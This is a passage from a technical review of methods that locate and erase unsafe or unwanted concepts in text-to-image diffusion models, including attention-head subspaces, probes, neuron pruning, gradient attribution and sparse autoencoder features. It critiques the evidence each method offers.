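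A smaller problem is that the procedure fits the subspace to the unsafe prompts and then scores the same prompts, which inflates the unsafe share. With 1,000 independent vectors the effect would be slight. Fitting ten directions to pure noise, for example, would raise the average score from 0.08 to no more than about 0.14. But the vectors are not independent. If Unsafe-1K has about a thousand prompts, as its name suggests, and includes every combination with the 30 templates, it has only about 33 pairings of subject and modifier. The subspace may fit those few subjects better than it would fit new ones.

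The safeguard's directions may include something about people in general. Yang and colleagues tested the finished safeguard on harmless prompts, using a vision-language model to score how well the pictures matched them. The score rose from 87.2 to 89.8 for food and from 86.0 to 88.1 for scenery, but fell from 88.4 to 87.7 for people. The drop is too small to prove much, but it occurred in the category closest to nudity.

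### Beyond the calibration prompts

SafeRoPE takes its name from rotary positional embedding, the method by which FLUX.1 rotates queries and keys to encode where a token is. The safeguard adds a learned rotation within the unsafe subspace of each selected head:

q̃ = Uᵣ exp(LRS(q) · A) Uᵣᵀq + (I − UᵣUᵣᵀ)q

Here I is the identity matrix, and A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(LRS(q) · A) a rotation. A vector with a risk score near zero barely changes, and one with a high score rotates further. Rotation preserves length, so the rotated vector has the same risk score. The safeguard turns the unsafe component rather than removing it, so that queries and keys match differently.

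Training pushes A to change the model's predictions as much as possible on Unsafe-1K and as little as possible on COCO captions. Head selection used the same contrast, which may have confused style with safety. A good result on Unsafe-1K therefore cannot show whether the directions represent style or safety.

The public I2P prompts are a more independent test, because neither the subspaces nor the rotations came from them. On 854 of these prompts, the share of explicit pictures fell from 10.3 to 7.0 percent (from about 88 pictures to 60), a reduction of about a third, compared with 60 percent on Unsafe-1K. The directions also work on prompts that other people wrote, though apparently less well. Random rotations, which Yang and colleagues tried as a baseline, left 8.9 percent of the I2P pictures explicit (about 76). All three I2P percentages are uncertain because so few pictures were explicit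 to begin with.

Random rotations reduced the rate for blood from 68.1 to 26.0 percent, and the learned ones reduced it further, to 15.5 percent. This could mean that almost any change can disrupt pictures of blood. The result would still support the choice of subspace if the random rotations acted within the unsafe subspaces, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether they did. They also judged these pictures by their similarity to a short description of the concept, without a dedicated detector, so the rates are not comparable with those for nudity.

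The directions also transfer to FLUX.1-schnell, a faster variant of FLUX.1-dev that needs only about five denoising steps. Rotations learned on FLUX.1-dev reduced the variant's rate on Unsafe-1K from 41.9 to 23.6 percent, while rotations trained for the variant reduced it to 14.6 percent.

The risk scores of image tokens are better evidence that the directions represent more than a word. The single-stream blocks use the same weights for text and image, so Yang and colleagues could fit subspaces to text tokens in those blocks and use them to score image tokens. In their examples, the image tokens that score above 0.7 lie over the explicit parts of the picture. Image tokens aren't words, so a simple response to the spelling of "nude" cannot explain this.

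Two other explanations remain. Image tokens have already attended to the prompt in 19 blocks before these, so they may carry a trace of the word itself. The highlighted regions could also reflect bodies or skin in general. Yang and colleagues compare explicit with safe prompts, and the selected heads separate them more sharply than all heads together, for both image and text tokens. But they chose those heads for how well they separate the prompts. Pictures of clothed people and swimmers would be a more demanding comparison.

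### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) trains one for each head in each layer. Unlike the probes of Yang and colleagues, these take attention maps as input, which show how strongly tokens attend to each other but don't contain the underlying vectors.

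Each probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies every entry αᵢⱼ of the map by a weight Wᵢⱼ, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the example is unsafe:

p = σ(Σ Wᵢⱼαᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training fits the weights to examples labelled safe or unsafe, while a penalty on the weights' total size pushes most of them to zero. If three entries of a map are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and their weights are 4, 0 and −2, the weighted sum is 1.8, which gives a probability of 0.86.

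The training data are labelled text-image pairs that do not overlap with the test sets. The main text does not state how many pairs there are, where they come from, or how accurate the probes are. Accuracy on new examples would be the probes' most useful contribution here, because it measures how well each head's values separate the two classes. It could also be used to rank all heads, whereas SafeRoPE's rule only accepts or rejects them.

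Probes also have the advantage of being fitted to both classes, so they find what differs between unsafe and safe vectors, whereas the decomposition in SafeRoPE uses only unsafe vectors and finds what they have in common. In the invented head with unsafe vectors near (10, 2, 0) and safe vectors near (10, 0, 2), a probe with weights (0, 1, −1) gives the large shared entry no weight and outputs about 2 for unsafe vectors and about −2 for safe ones. The probe therefore separates the two classes perfectly in a head that SafeRoPE rejects.

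A probe will use any difference that helps it separate unsafe from safe prompts, including prompt style. If the unsafe examples all have elaborate modifiers and the safe ones don't, a probe can reach high accuracy without responding to nudity at all. Even with well-matched examples, high accuracy is only evidence that a head's features distinguish the two kinds of prompt. It doesn't show that the model relies on those features to generate unsafe images.

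Using attention maps as input creates another difficulty. Azam and colleagues generate images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which FLUX.1 represents with 4,096 image tokens. With 512 text positions, the image-to-text part of one head's map has about 2.1 million entries. If a probe has a weight for every entry, as the formula implies, it can fit a modest training set by chance unless the penalty is strong. Each weight is also tied to a fixed place in the image and a fixed position in the prompt. When a word moves from third to tenth place, its attention moves to another column, where the weights may be zero. The probe could therefore partly learn where explicit words and bodies usually appear in its training examples. Probes trained on the 128-entry vectors that Yang and colleagues collect would avoid this and could be compared directly with the unsafe subspaces.

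Azam and colleagues use the probes to steer generation. At each denoising step, their method adjusts the attention maps to lower the probes' total score while keeping the maps close to the originals. They tested it on a version of FLUX.1-dev with added weights trained for explicit pictures. On I2P, the share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity fell from 56.3 to 39.6 percent. On SneakyPrompts, a set of prompts written to evade filters, it fell only from 81.5 to 70.5 percent. Azam and colleagues suspect that the probes learned too few of the implicit ways a prompt can be unsafe.

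Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, flagged 8.1 percent of the I2P pictures before the intervention and 1.7 percent after it, far fewer than NudeNet in both cases. Because labels of what counts as unsafe vary this much, what a probe detects depends heavily on who or what labelled its training examples.

The steering also adjusts the maps of all heads together, so its success doesn't show which heads mattered. Azam and colleagues show how attention changes in three blocks, but do not list the heads with the most informative probes. They also swap the numbers of double-stream and single-stream blocks, which matters when comparing their blocks with those of other studies.

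## Neurons and weights: paired prompts and gradient attribution

Searching only the attention heads misses what the feed-forward layers contribute to an image. Those layers have too many neurons and weights to switch off one at a time, so researchers score them all at once from a small number of runs. Some methods compare the model's activity under two prompts, while others use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a weight.

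### Paired prompts in ConceptPrune

ConceptPrune (Chavhan et al., ICLR 2025) adapts Wanda, a technique for making language models smaller. Wanda estimates how much each weight contributes to its layer's output and deletes the weights that contribute least. ConceptPrune instead deletes the weights that contribute most when the prompt contains a certain concept.

The calibration prompts come in pairs, one with the concept and one without. For Van Gogh's style, a pair might be "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", and other pairs replace the cat with a dog, a mouse or a bear. For nudity, both prompts are "a photo of a ..." followed by a word for a person, and one adds "naked". For most objects, the pairs resemble "a parachute in a garden" and "a garden". The program resets the random seed before every prompt, so any difference between the two runs comes from the words.

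At each denoising step the program records the intermediate vector h of every feed-forward layer at every image position. The weight in row i and column j of the second matrix W₂ connects coordinate j of h to output i. Its score is

S[i, j] = |W₂[i, j]| · ‖hⱼ‖

where ‖hⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of coordinate j over all positions and prompts. Each weight gets one score from the prompts with the concept and another from the prompts without it. Chavhan and colleagues call the weight a "skilled neuron" at that step if it meets two conditions:

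1. Its score with the concept is among the top k percent of its row.
2. Its score with the concept is higher than its score without the concept.

They set k to 1 for nudity and to 2 for styles and objects. Finally, they set a weight to zero if it was skilled in any of the early steps, which are the first 9 of 50 for nudity and the first 10 for styles and objects. These weights stay at zero throughout every later run.

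### One row by hand

Take an invented row of five weights, and let the first condition keep the top two:

| Column | Weight | ‖hⱼ‖ with concept | ‖hⱼ‖ without | Score with | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Columns 2 and 1 have the highest scores with the concept. Column 1 fails the second condition because 2.0 is less than 2.5, so only the weight in column 2 is skilled. Suppose only column 4 changes at the next step, and its norms rise to 2.5 with the concept and 2.4 without it. Its scores are now 2.25 and 2.16, so it is in the top two and also meets the second condition. The union over the two steps contains columns 2 and 4, so the pruned row is (0.5, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.2).

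The coordinate in column 3 increases ninefold in response to the concept, far more than any other, but its weight in this row is kept because the weight is small. Its weights in other rows may still be removed if they are larger. The coordinate in column 4 hardly responds, but its weight is removed because it is the largest in the row.

In the second condition, |W₂[i, j]| appears in both scores and cancels out, which leaves a comparison of ‖hⱼ‖ with and without the concept. All the weights in a column therefore pass or fail together. Although ConceptPrune selects individual weights, its evidence about the concept applies to whole coordinates, which are neurons in the usual sense. The first condition then determines which of their weights are selected, strongly favoring large ones.

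The second condition also requires no margin. If the added words changed the activity only slightly and in no consistent direction, about half the columns would have a higher norm with the added words, and about half of the top-ranked weights would pass. The union then gives each weight nine or ten chances to qualify.

In the method's best-known result, Chavhan and colleagues found that skilled weights make up 1 to 3 percent of the matrices they searched, or about 0.12 percent of all weights in the model. The choice of k largely determines this share, since no more than k percent of a row can qualify at any one step. A meaningless concept would give a similarly small share, so the figure does little to support their conclusion that a tiny part of the model generates the concept. How the images change when these weights are removed is more informative.

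*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about ranking weights by size. It treats the weights of one neuron in the cross-attention key and value matrices as a vector and argues that a concept depends more on the vector's direction than on its length. Rotating all the vectors in a layer together by a small amount changed what the model drew for "cat". Deleting a few entries also changes a vector's direction, which may be part of why pruning works, even if size is a poor guide to which entries matter.

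### What the pruned model draws

Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced nude images for 796 of the 4,703 public I2P prompts before pruning and for 47 after it, a reduction of 94.1 percent. ESD, an erasure method that fine-tunes the model without searching for relevant weights, reduced the number by 88 percent.

Chavhan and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time and used an image classifier to label the generated pictures. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8 percent of pictures and the objects that should have remained in 80.4 percent. Erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed a few related breeds.

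Erasing artists' styles had some effect on ordinary pictures. Averaged over five artists, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.3 to 29.9, and FID, for which lower is better, rose from 14.5 to 16.9.

Chavhan and colleagues also reversed the second condition, deleting weights that scored higher on the prompt without the concept. In their examples, this removed the object and kept Van Gogh's style. Weight size alone cannot explain this contrast, so comparing the two prompts must add some information. However, the evidence is only a few pictures, and they report no count of how often the reversal works.

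### One sentence frame per concept

The calibration set uses only one sentence frame for each concept. In the style pairs, the animal varies, but the style prompt always ends with "in the style of" and the artist's name, while the reference prompt ends after the animal. A coordinate that responds to any request for a style is therefore counted as one that responds to Van Gogh. Similarly, "naked" is the only adjective in the nudity pairs, and a coordinate might respond just as strongly to "tall" or "tired". The parachute is the only foreground object in the object pairs, so a coordinate might respond to any foreground object.

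Li and colleagues used ConceptPrune to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked the model for pictures in the styles of Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol. A classifier failed to find the requested style in 39.2 percent of these pictures, compared with 6.2 percent for the original model. For five everyday objects, the failure rate rose only from 0.7 to 0.9 percent.

This pattern would be expected if many of the deleted weights served style in general. But the calibration prompts may not be the only cause. ESD, which does not use paired prompts to select weights, raised the failure rate for the other artists to 37.0 percent, so painters' styles may overlap inside the model. Using "a cat in the style of Monet" as the reference prompt would help separate the two explanations, because it would keep the request for a style constant and change only the artist.

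For nudity, the equivalent prompt would describe a clothed person and include its own adjective. Using several sentence frames would also help, because a weight that qualifies under all of them is less likely to depend on the wording of any one.

### Neurons in value projections

*NeurErase* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches cross-attention instead. According to Li and colleagues, it identifies concept-related neurons in the value projections and deactivates them during the early denoising steps. Unlike ConceptPrune, it therefore leaves the model unchanged during the later steps.

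These neurons cover the content that attention maps leave out. But a value vector in a U-Net depends only on the text, so its neurons take the same values at every denoising step, whatever the picture looks like. If such a neuron is active for "nude", this shows only that the text encoder and the projection distinguish the word. ConceptPrune's coordinates at least belong to image tokens, whose activity reflects the picture as it forms.

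Neurons in value projections are especially likely to respond to a word rather than to what it means in the picture. Distinguishing the two would require some prompts that use "nude" for the lipstick shade and others that imply nudity without using the word.

### Whole modules in CeFlune

Li and colleagues search at a much coarser scale. Their method, CeFlune, scores whole linear modules, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 264. Its design comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare brain activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune uses a prompt such as "parachute" as the task and an empty prompt as rest.

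CeFlune first reduces a module's input and output to one number each. For a vector h the number is

ψ(h) = (share of entries that are not practically zero) · (Σ|hₙ| / ‖h‖)

For the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, ψ is 1 · 7/5 = 1.4. For (5, 0), it is 0.5 · 5/5 = 0.5. ψ is high when activity is spread evenly over many entries and low when it is concentrated in a few. The vector (30, 40) also gives 1.4, so ψ would stay the same if a concept made a module's whole output ten times stronger without changing its pattern.

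A module's response is ψ of its output minus ψ of its input. The program records this response at every denoising step and averages it over 60 random seeds, which gives one curve for the concept prompt and another for the empty prompt. It then applies a Spearman test, which checks whether the two curves rise and fall together. CeFlune selects a module if the test finds no significant correlation at a threshold of p = 0.05. If fewer than two modules qualify, it adds those whose curves move in opposite directions.

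This rule can miss large differences. Suppose a module's responses over five steps are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the empty prompt and 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 with "parachute". The order is identical, so the correlation is perfect and CeFlune rejects the module, although the concept raised every response by ten. Another module might stay close to 3 under both prompts, with small random fluctuations. Its curves would probably be uncorrelated, so CeFlune would select it. Averaging over seeds reduces the fluctuations, but a lack of correlation still doesn't show that a module responds to the concept.

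For the parachute concept, CeFlune selected six modules, which contain 11.2 million weights. ConceptPrune changed about one-eleventh as many weights (0.99 million), but they were spread over 16 modules. Li and colleagues fine-tune the selected modules instead of deleting them, partly because some modules respond to several concepts.

They also tested how much the selection depends on the random seeds, which few studies of this kind report. They compared the modules chosen from fewer seeds with the modules chosen from all 60, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of modules in both sets divided by the number in either. The average similarity was 20 percent with one seed, 45 percent with 20, 75 percent with 30 and 83 percent with 50. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples were part of the full set of 60. Two separate samples of 30 seeds would probably agree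 less.

The result applies only to CeFlune's own statistic and to one concept, but it makes a list of components from a single seed hard to trust. Researchers could easily run the same check on other methods. ConceptPrune averages over many prompts, which may offset some of the variation in the noise, but Chavhan and colleagues do not report how much its selection changes with the seed.

### What an empty prompt leaves uncontrolled

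"Parachute" differs from an empty prompt in more than the parachute. It contains a word, it asks for a definite object, and it gives the model something to follow throughout the run. A module that responds to any of these can qualify. Three possible baselines show how much the comparison matters:

| "A parachute in a garden" compared with | What a difference in activity may reflect |
|---|---|
| an empty prompt | any text at all, a garden, an added object, or a parachute |
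| "a garden" | an added object, or a parachute |
| "a teapot in a garden" | the choice between a parachute and a teapot |

CeFlune makes the first kind of comparison and ConceptPrune the second. The two differ even more for nudity. CeFlune's empty prompt doesn't mention a person, so modules that help draw any human body may be counted as nudity modules, whereas both prompts in each ConceptPrune pair include a person.

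Li and colleagues ran their search for 40 concepts and found that some pairs from different categories shared many of their selected modules, with a Jaccard similarity of up to 0.71. Modules that respond to text in general could produce this overlap, but they cannot account for the whole selection because the overlap varied considerably from pair to pair. Removing the modules that are also selected for an unrelated word, such as "teapot", would show how much of each selection is specific to the concept.

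The empty prompt has the practical advantage that the researcher doesn't have to choose a reference. ConceptPrune requires the researcher to decide what remains when the concept is gone, which is much less obvious for violence or horror than for a naked person. But a difference from the empty prompt is only evidence that a component responds to the prompt, unless further comparisons narrow down the cause.

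### From knock-outs to weight times gradient

A weight may carry a lot of activity to an output that later layers don't use. Nguyen, Phan and Doan therefore estimate how the model would change without the weight in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024; NeurIPS 2025). They call their method Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD).

Let J be a number that measures how strongly the model expresses a concept. Knocking out a weight means setting it to zero. Write mᵢ = 1 if weight i remains and mᵢ = 0 if it is knocked out. CAD assumes that each weight makes a separate contribution αᵢ, so that

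J ≈ b + Σ αᵢmᵢ

where b is a constant. One way to find the contributions is to knock out thousands of random sets of weights, measure J each time and fit the equation to the results. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an earlier study needed 100,000 trials to explain one prediction of an image classifier and 200,000 for a language model. The cost would be prohibitive for a diffusion model, which takes many steps to make a picture.

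A first-order Taylor expansion avoids the trials. If S is the set of knocked-out weights, then

J(before) − J(after) ≈ Σ αᵢ, summed over S, by the linear model

J(before) − J(after) ≈ Σ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ, summed over S, by the Taylor expansion

so αᵢ ≈ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ. The gradient ∂J/∂wᵢ gives the change in J for a small change in the weight, and multiplying by wᵢ extends it to the full distance from the weight's present value to zero. A single forward and backward pass yields the scores of all weights.

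For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 scores 1.0, and a weight of −0.4 with a gradient of −1.5 scores 0.6. Knocking out both should lower J by about 1.6. A weight of 3 with a gradient of zero scores zero, even if a lot of activity passes through it.

For a feed-forward weight, one can write this score in almost the same form as ConceptPrune's. If p runs over the image positions and gᵢ(p) is the gradient of J with respect to output i at position p, then

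ConceptPrune: |W₂[i, j]| · √(Σ hⱼ(p)²)

CAD: W₂[i, j] · Σ gᵢ(p)hⱼ(p)

Both multiply the weight by the activity of coordinate j. CAD also accounts for whether that activity affects J at each position, and it keeps the sign. Nguyen and colleagues found that some components have negative scores and suppress a concept.

### What CAD measures as the concept

The meaning of a CAD score depends entirely on J. To erase a concept such as "parachute", Nguyen and colleagues generate pictures of it with the model, add noise to them, and have the model predict the noise twice, once with the concept prompt and once with a base prompt. J is the average squared distance between the two predictions. If J is zero, the model predicts the same noise with the "parachute" prompt as with the base prompt.

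The base prompt is normally empty, so CAD has the same weakness as CeFlune. A weight that the model needs to respond to any noun will raise J for "parachute" and receive a high score. However, the formula accepts any base prompt. If the base were "a photo of a person" and the target were the same sentence plus "naked", J would measure only what the extra word changes. This would combine ConceptPrune's better comparison with CAD's better estimate of effect.

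J also concerns the predicted noise rather than the finished image. A weight could change the prediction without visibly changing the image, or cause a small early change that later steps amplify.

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used the product of weight and gradient before CAD did. It used the product to find "concept neurons", its term for single weights in the key and value projections of cross-attention. The aim was to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. The gradient comes from a loss that measures how badly the model reproduces that subject, so a positive product marks a weight that hinders the reproduction. *Cones* switches these weights off to make the subject appear, so its "concept neurons" play almost the opposite role to the skilled neurons that Chavhan and colleagues later switched off to remove a concept.

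### How well the predictions hold

To test the approximation, Nguyen and colleagues knocked out a small random set of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the actual change in J with the change predicted by summing the weights' scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and describe the Pearson correlation between the two as good.

This supports the scores as a guide to small, random changes. But a correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were half the true size. Erasure also targets the highest-scoring weights together rather than a random set, so the predicted change is much larger than in the test, and the Taylor expansion becomes less reliable as the change grows. The sum of the scores can even exceed J, which would predict a negative value for J, although a squared distance can't fall below zero. Comparing predicted and actual changes for the top-ranked weights would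 test the approximation where the method relies on it.

CAD can miss weights that can replace each other. Suppose J = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂ and both weights equal 1. J stays at 1 if either weight is knocked out, but falls to 0 if both are. The gradient with respect to w₁ is 1 − w₂ = 0, and the same holds for w₂, so both weights score zero and neither would make the list. CAD therefore predicts no change even when both are knocked out. Gradients taken with both weights at half their size would reveal them, since each gradient would then be 0.5.

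### Erasing objects

Nguyen and colleagues used the scores to erase the same ten object classes that Chavhan and colleagues had used. They knocked out 0.1 percent of the components in Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 500 pictures per class and had a classifier label them. For comparison they ran ConceptPrune themselves, along with UCE, an erasure method that rewrites the cross-attention projections without first scoring their weights. The averages over the ten classes are:

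| Method | Erased class recognised (%) | Other classes recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| CAD | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3 | 66.0 |
| UCE | 3.3 | 78.9 |

CAD removes nearly all of the target but lowers scores on the other classes by seven percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this loss to components that serve several concepts. UCE removes slightly less of the target but does not lower the average score on the other classes, so locating weights first did not protect those classes best here.

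ConceptPrune did much worse in this comparison than in Chavhan and colleagues' own tests, where the averages were 1.8 and 80.4 percent. Chavhan and colleagues used a different model, version 1.5. Another difference is a setting that controls how consistently a weight must qualify during the early steps before the program deletes it. The ConceptPrune paper does not explain this setting, so Nguyen and colleagues had to choose a value. The change of model may explain part of the gap, but if the selected weights really produced the concept, the results should not depend so strongly on this setting.

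The figures for CAD come from the feed-forward layers. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the same procedure to self-attention, the classifier still recognised the erased class in 5.3 percent of pictures, and recognition of the other classes fell to 58.0 percent. For cross-attention, the figures were 25.4 and 42.3 percent, both worse. They infer that weights outside the feed-forward layers are highly entangled, meaning the same weights serve many concepts.

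That would be a good reason to search feed-forward layers first. However, the empty base prompt could produce a similar result. All text enters a U-Net through cross-attention, so the weights there that distinguish "parachute" from an empty prompt may well handle text in general. Repeating the test with a base prompt closer to "parachute" would show whether the cross-attention weights are entangled or the comparison selected the wrong ones.

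### Erasing nudity

For nudity, Nguyen and colleagues scored the weights with the prompt "naked" and knocked out 0.075 percent of the components. This cut NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts from 798 to 43, compared with 62 for ConceptPrune. CAD did no measurable damage to ordinary pictures. The CLIP score on COCO captions went from 31.32 to 31.30, and FID improved from 14.1 to 12.4.

Each detection is a label for a body part, so one picture can contribute several. The original total of 798 is almost the same as the 796 that Chavhan and colleagues describe as prompts, so both groups may have counted labels. Nearly half of the 798 labels are armpits, bellies and feet. The other 404 fall to 28 with CAD and to 23 with ConceptPrune. CAD's lead therefore comes from body parts that many policies would not treat as unsafe, and the two methods perform about equally on the rest.

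This makes it difficult to say which score finds the better nudity weights. CAD's empty base prompt may lead it to select weights involved in drawing bodies in general, which would explain its greater effect on bellies and feet. The COCO results do not rule this out, since everyday captions rarely call for much bare skin. Counting bellies and feet in pictures of swimmers before and after the change would be more informative.

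CAD also works on other models. Detections on I2P fell from 748 to 95 in Stable Diffusion XL and from 761 to 277 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses joint attention, they fell from 514 to 157, but the CLIP score also dropped, from 32.1 to 30.6.

ConceptPrune worked poorly when Li and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 3. Averaged over six concepts, the target was missing from 97.8 percent of pictures, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 25.4 to 15.2. The pruned model had largely stopped following prompts, so the absence of the target concepts is not evidence that the deleted weights were specific to them. The adaptation may be at fault, since the share of weights that can be pruned from a U-Net could be far too large for a transformer.

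## Sparse features: an answer to neurons that serve several concepts

Deleting a polysemantic neuron damages every concept it helps represent. If a neuron responds to both horses and grass, deleting it to remove horses will also degrade images of meadows. Such neurons are probably common, because a layer with about a thousand coordinates has to represent many more than a thousand kinds of content.

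*Concept Acupuncturist* uses this argument against neuron-level methods such as ConceptPrune. It relies on earlier interpretability research for the claim that polysemantic neurons exist, and does not measure what single neurons respond to. Its own evidence is that erasure methods damage unrelated pictures. The comparison includes UCE, which selects no neurons, and *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which alters learned features instead of neurons. The figures below are averages over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. FID here compares pictures of unrelated content before and after erasure.

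| Method | SDXL: target missing (%) | SDXL: FID | SD 1.4: target missing (%) | SD 1.4: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 77.9 | 197.3 | 51.3 | 81.1 |
| UCE | 45.0 | 96.7 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| SAeUron | 42.1 | 47.4 | 97.4 | 266.8 |
| *Concept Acupuncturist* | 89.2 | 43.4 | 95.4 | 82.3 |

The SDXL results fit the argument. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, ConceptPrune and Concept Acupuncturist do about the same damage, although Concept Acupuncturist removes the target far more often.

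The damage may have causes other than polysemantic neurons. ConceptPrune's FID for nudity on SDXL is 258.8, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a few neighbouring concepts, and Li and colleagues saw something similar when they adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 3. SAeUron does the most damage on Stable Diffusion 1.4 even though it works on features instead of neurons, so the strength of an intervention must matter too. Much of Concept Acupuncturist's advantage could come from training the model to keep its behaviour on harmless prompts, which ConceptPrune does not do. A fairer test would use the same training with neurons in place of features.

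### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Cywiński and Deja use the form

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds. Training minimises

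L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the error when reconstructing from features that have long been inactive, and including it helps bring those features back into use.

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons and the SAE's dictionary has three directions: (0.6, 0.8) for "horse", (1, 0) for "grass" and (0, 1) for "fence". Here k is 2 and b is zero. A patch that shows a horse on grass has the activation (5, 4). The SAE can reconstruct this exactly as 5 times "horse" plus 2 times "grass", which is (3, 4) + (2, 0). Keeping only the "horse" part would leave a reconstruction error of 4.

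The first neuron is polysemantic, since its value of 5 is the sum of 3 from the horse and 2 from the grass. Switching it off gives (0, 4), which removes all the grass and leaves part of the horse. Setting the "horse" feature to zero gives (2, 0), which leaves the grass unchanged.

Some papers call these features "neurons", but they belong to the added network. The "horse" feature changes both original neurons in the example, and in a real model one feature can change every coordinate of a layer.

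### Matching a feature to a concept

Training does not attach names to the features. To find those that belong to a concept, Cywiński and Deja compare average activations on prompts with and without it. If μᵢ(c) is the average of feature i with the concept and μᵢ(¬c) the average without it, the score at a given denoising step is

score(i) = μᵢ(c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(c) − μᵢ(¬c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(¬c)

Suppose the averages for "horse", "grass" and "fence" are 4, 3 and 1 on horse prompts and 0.2, 3 and 1.8 on other prompts. The "horse" feature's share of the total is 0.50 on horse prompts and 0.04 on other prompts, so its score is 0.46. "Grass" scores −0.225 even though its average is 3 in both cases, because the score compares shares.

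For styles, the prompts without the concept are the same 20 sentences with the names of other styles. A feature that responds to any request for a style should therefore score low for Van Gogh. This avoids the weakness of ConceptPrune's style pairs.

### Four methods compared

SAeUron and Concept Acupuncturist decompose activations in the image network. SNCE, presented in *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025), decomposes those of the text encoder. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evidently also decomposes text encoder activations, since its method chooses its layer based on the attention between words.

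| Method | Activations | Features altered | Erasure | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | one U-Net cross-attention block | 1 per style, 1.9 per object on average | target not recognised: styles 96.8%, objects 84.2% | others of the same kind recognised: styles 98.7%, objects 90.1% |
| SNCE | text encoder, block 9 | 1, 10 or 20 | nudity detections: 646 to 25, 23 or 17 | CLIP score: 31.34 to 30.97, 30.89 or 30.87 |
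| OrthoEraser | text encoder, layer 10 | a top-ranked set | nudity detections: 646 to 5 | CLIP score: 31.34 to 31.33 |
| *Concept Acupuncturist* | one of four U-Net cross-attention blocks | 2 for nudity, 8 for churches, 9 for parachutes | nudity missing: 11.6% to 97.6% of pictures | FID 39.1 |

**SAeUron.** Cywiński and Deja used an existing version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. Their SAEs have 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active at each image position. During generation, SAeUron multiplies a selected feature by a negative number wherever its activation is above average.

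SAeUron works better for styles than for objects. Erasing an object also reduced the share of pictures with a recognisable style to 76.8 percent. Averaged over all three measures, SAeUron scored 83.7 percent for objects, compared with 94.3 for SalUn, which fine-tunes selected parameters of the model. The negative multiplier ranges from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats, but these values are hard to compare because the method also scales them by the feature's average activation. A negative multiplier not only removes a feature but pushes its activation in the opposite direction, so a successful erasure doesn't prove that the feature represented the whole concept.

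**SNCE.** He and colleagues had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They kept only features that were active with the concept and never without it. They ranked each feature by the number of tokens that activated it, multiplied by its average activation. As in ConceptPrune, a feature could pass because it responds to any adjective.

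The "single neuron" of the title is one of 3,072 SAE features, and its direction can affect all 768 coordinates of the text encoder's activations. As written, He and colleagues' formula subtracts an amount that depends on the feature's activation for the concept words, not for the user's prompt, so it would push every prompt away from "naked", even those where the feature is inactive. Nudity detections fell from 646 to 25, which shows that one direction is enough to suppress most nudity, but not that the feature responded to nudity in those prompts.

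**OrthoEraser.** Shi and colleagues score features by the same product of frequency and average activation, but subtract its value on harmless prompts. They say only that they alter the top-ranked features, and they plot the scores of the first 50. They then temporarily remove these features, run the SAE again and record which other features change most. They treat those "coupled" features as harmless content to protect.

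If d is the combined contribution of the sensitive features, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the coupled directions, the method subtracts a multiple of

d* = (I − QQᵀ)d

In the example with the horse, d is (3, 4). Protecting "grass" means leaving the first coordinate alone, so d* is (0, 4). Shi and colleagues subtract three times d*, because smaller amounts left some nudity in the pictures.

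Suppressing an equally large random set of features left 598 detections, so the choice of features matters. Amplifying the selected features raised the count by 7 percent, from 646 to 691. Suppressing only the coupled features left 604 detections but lowered the CLIP score to 29.95, which supports the claim that these features carry harmless content.

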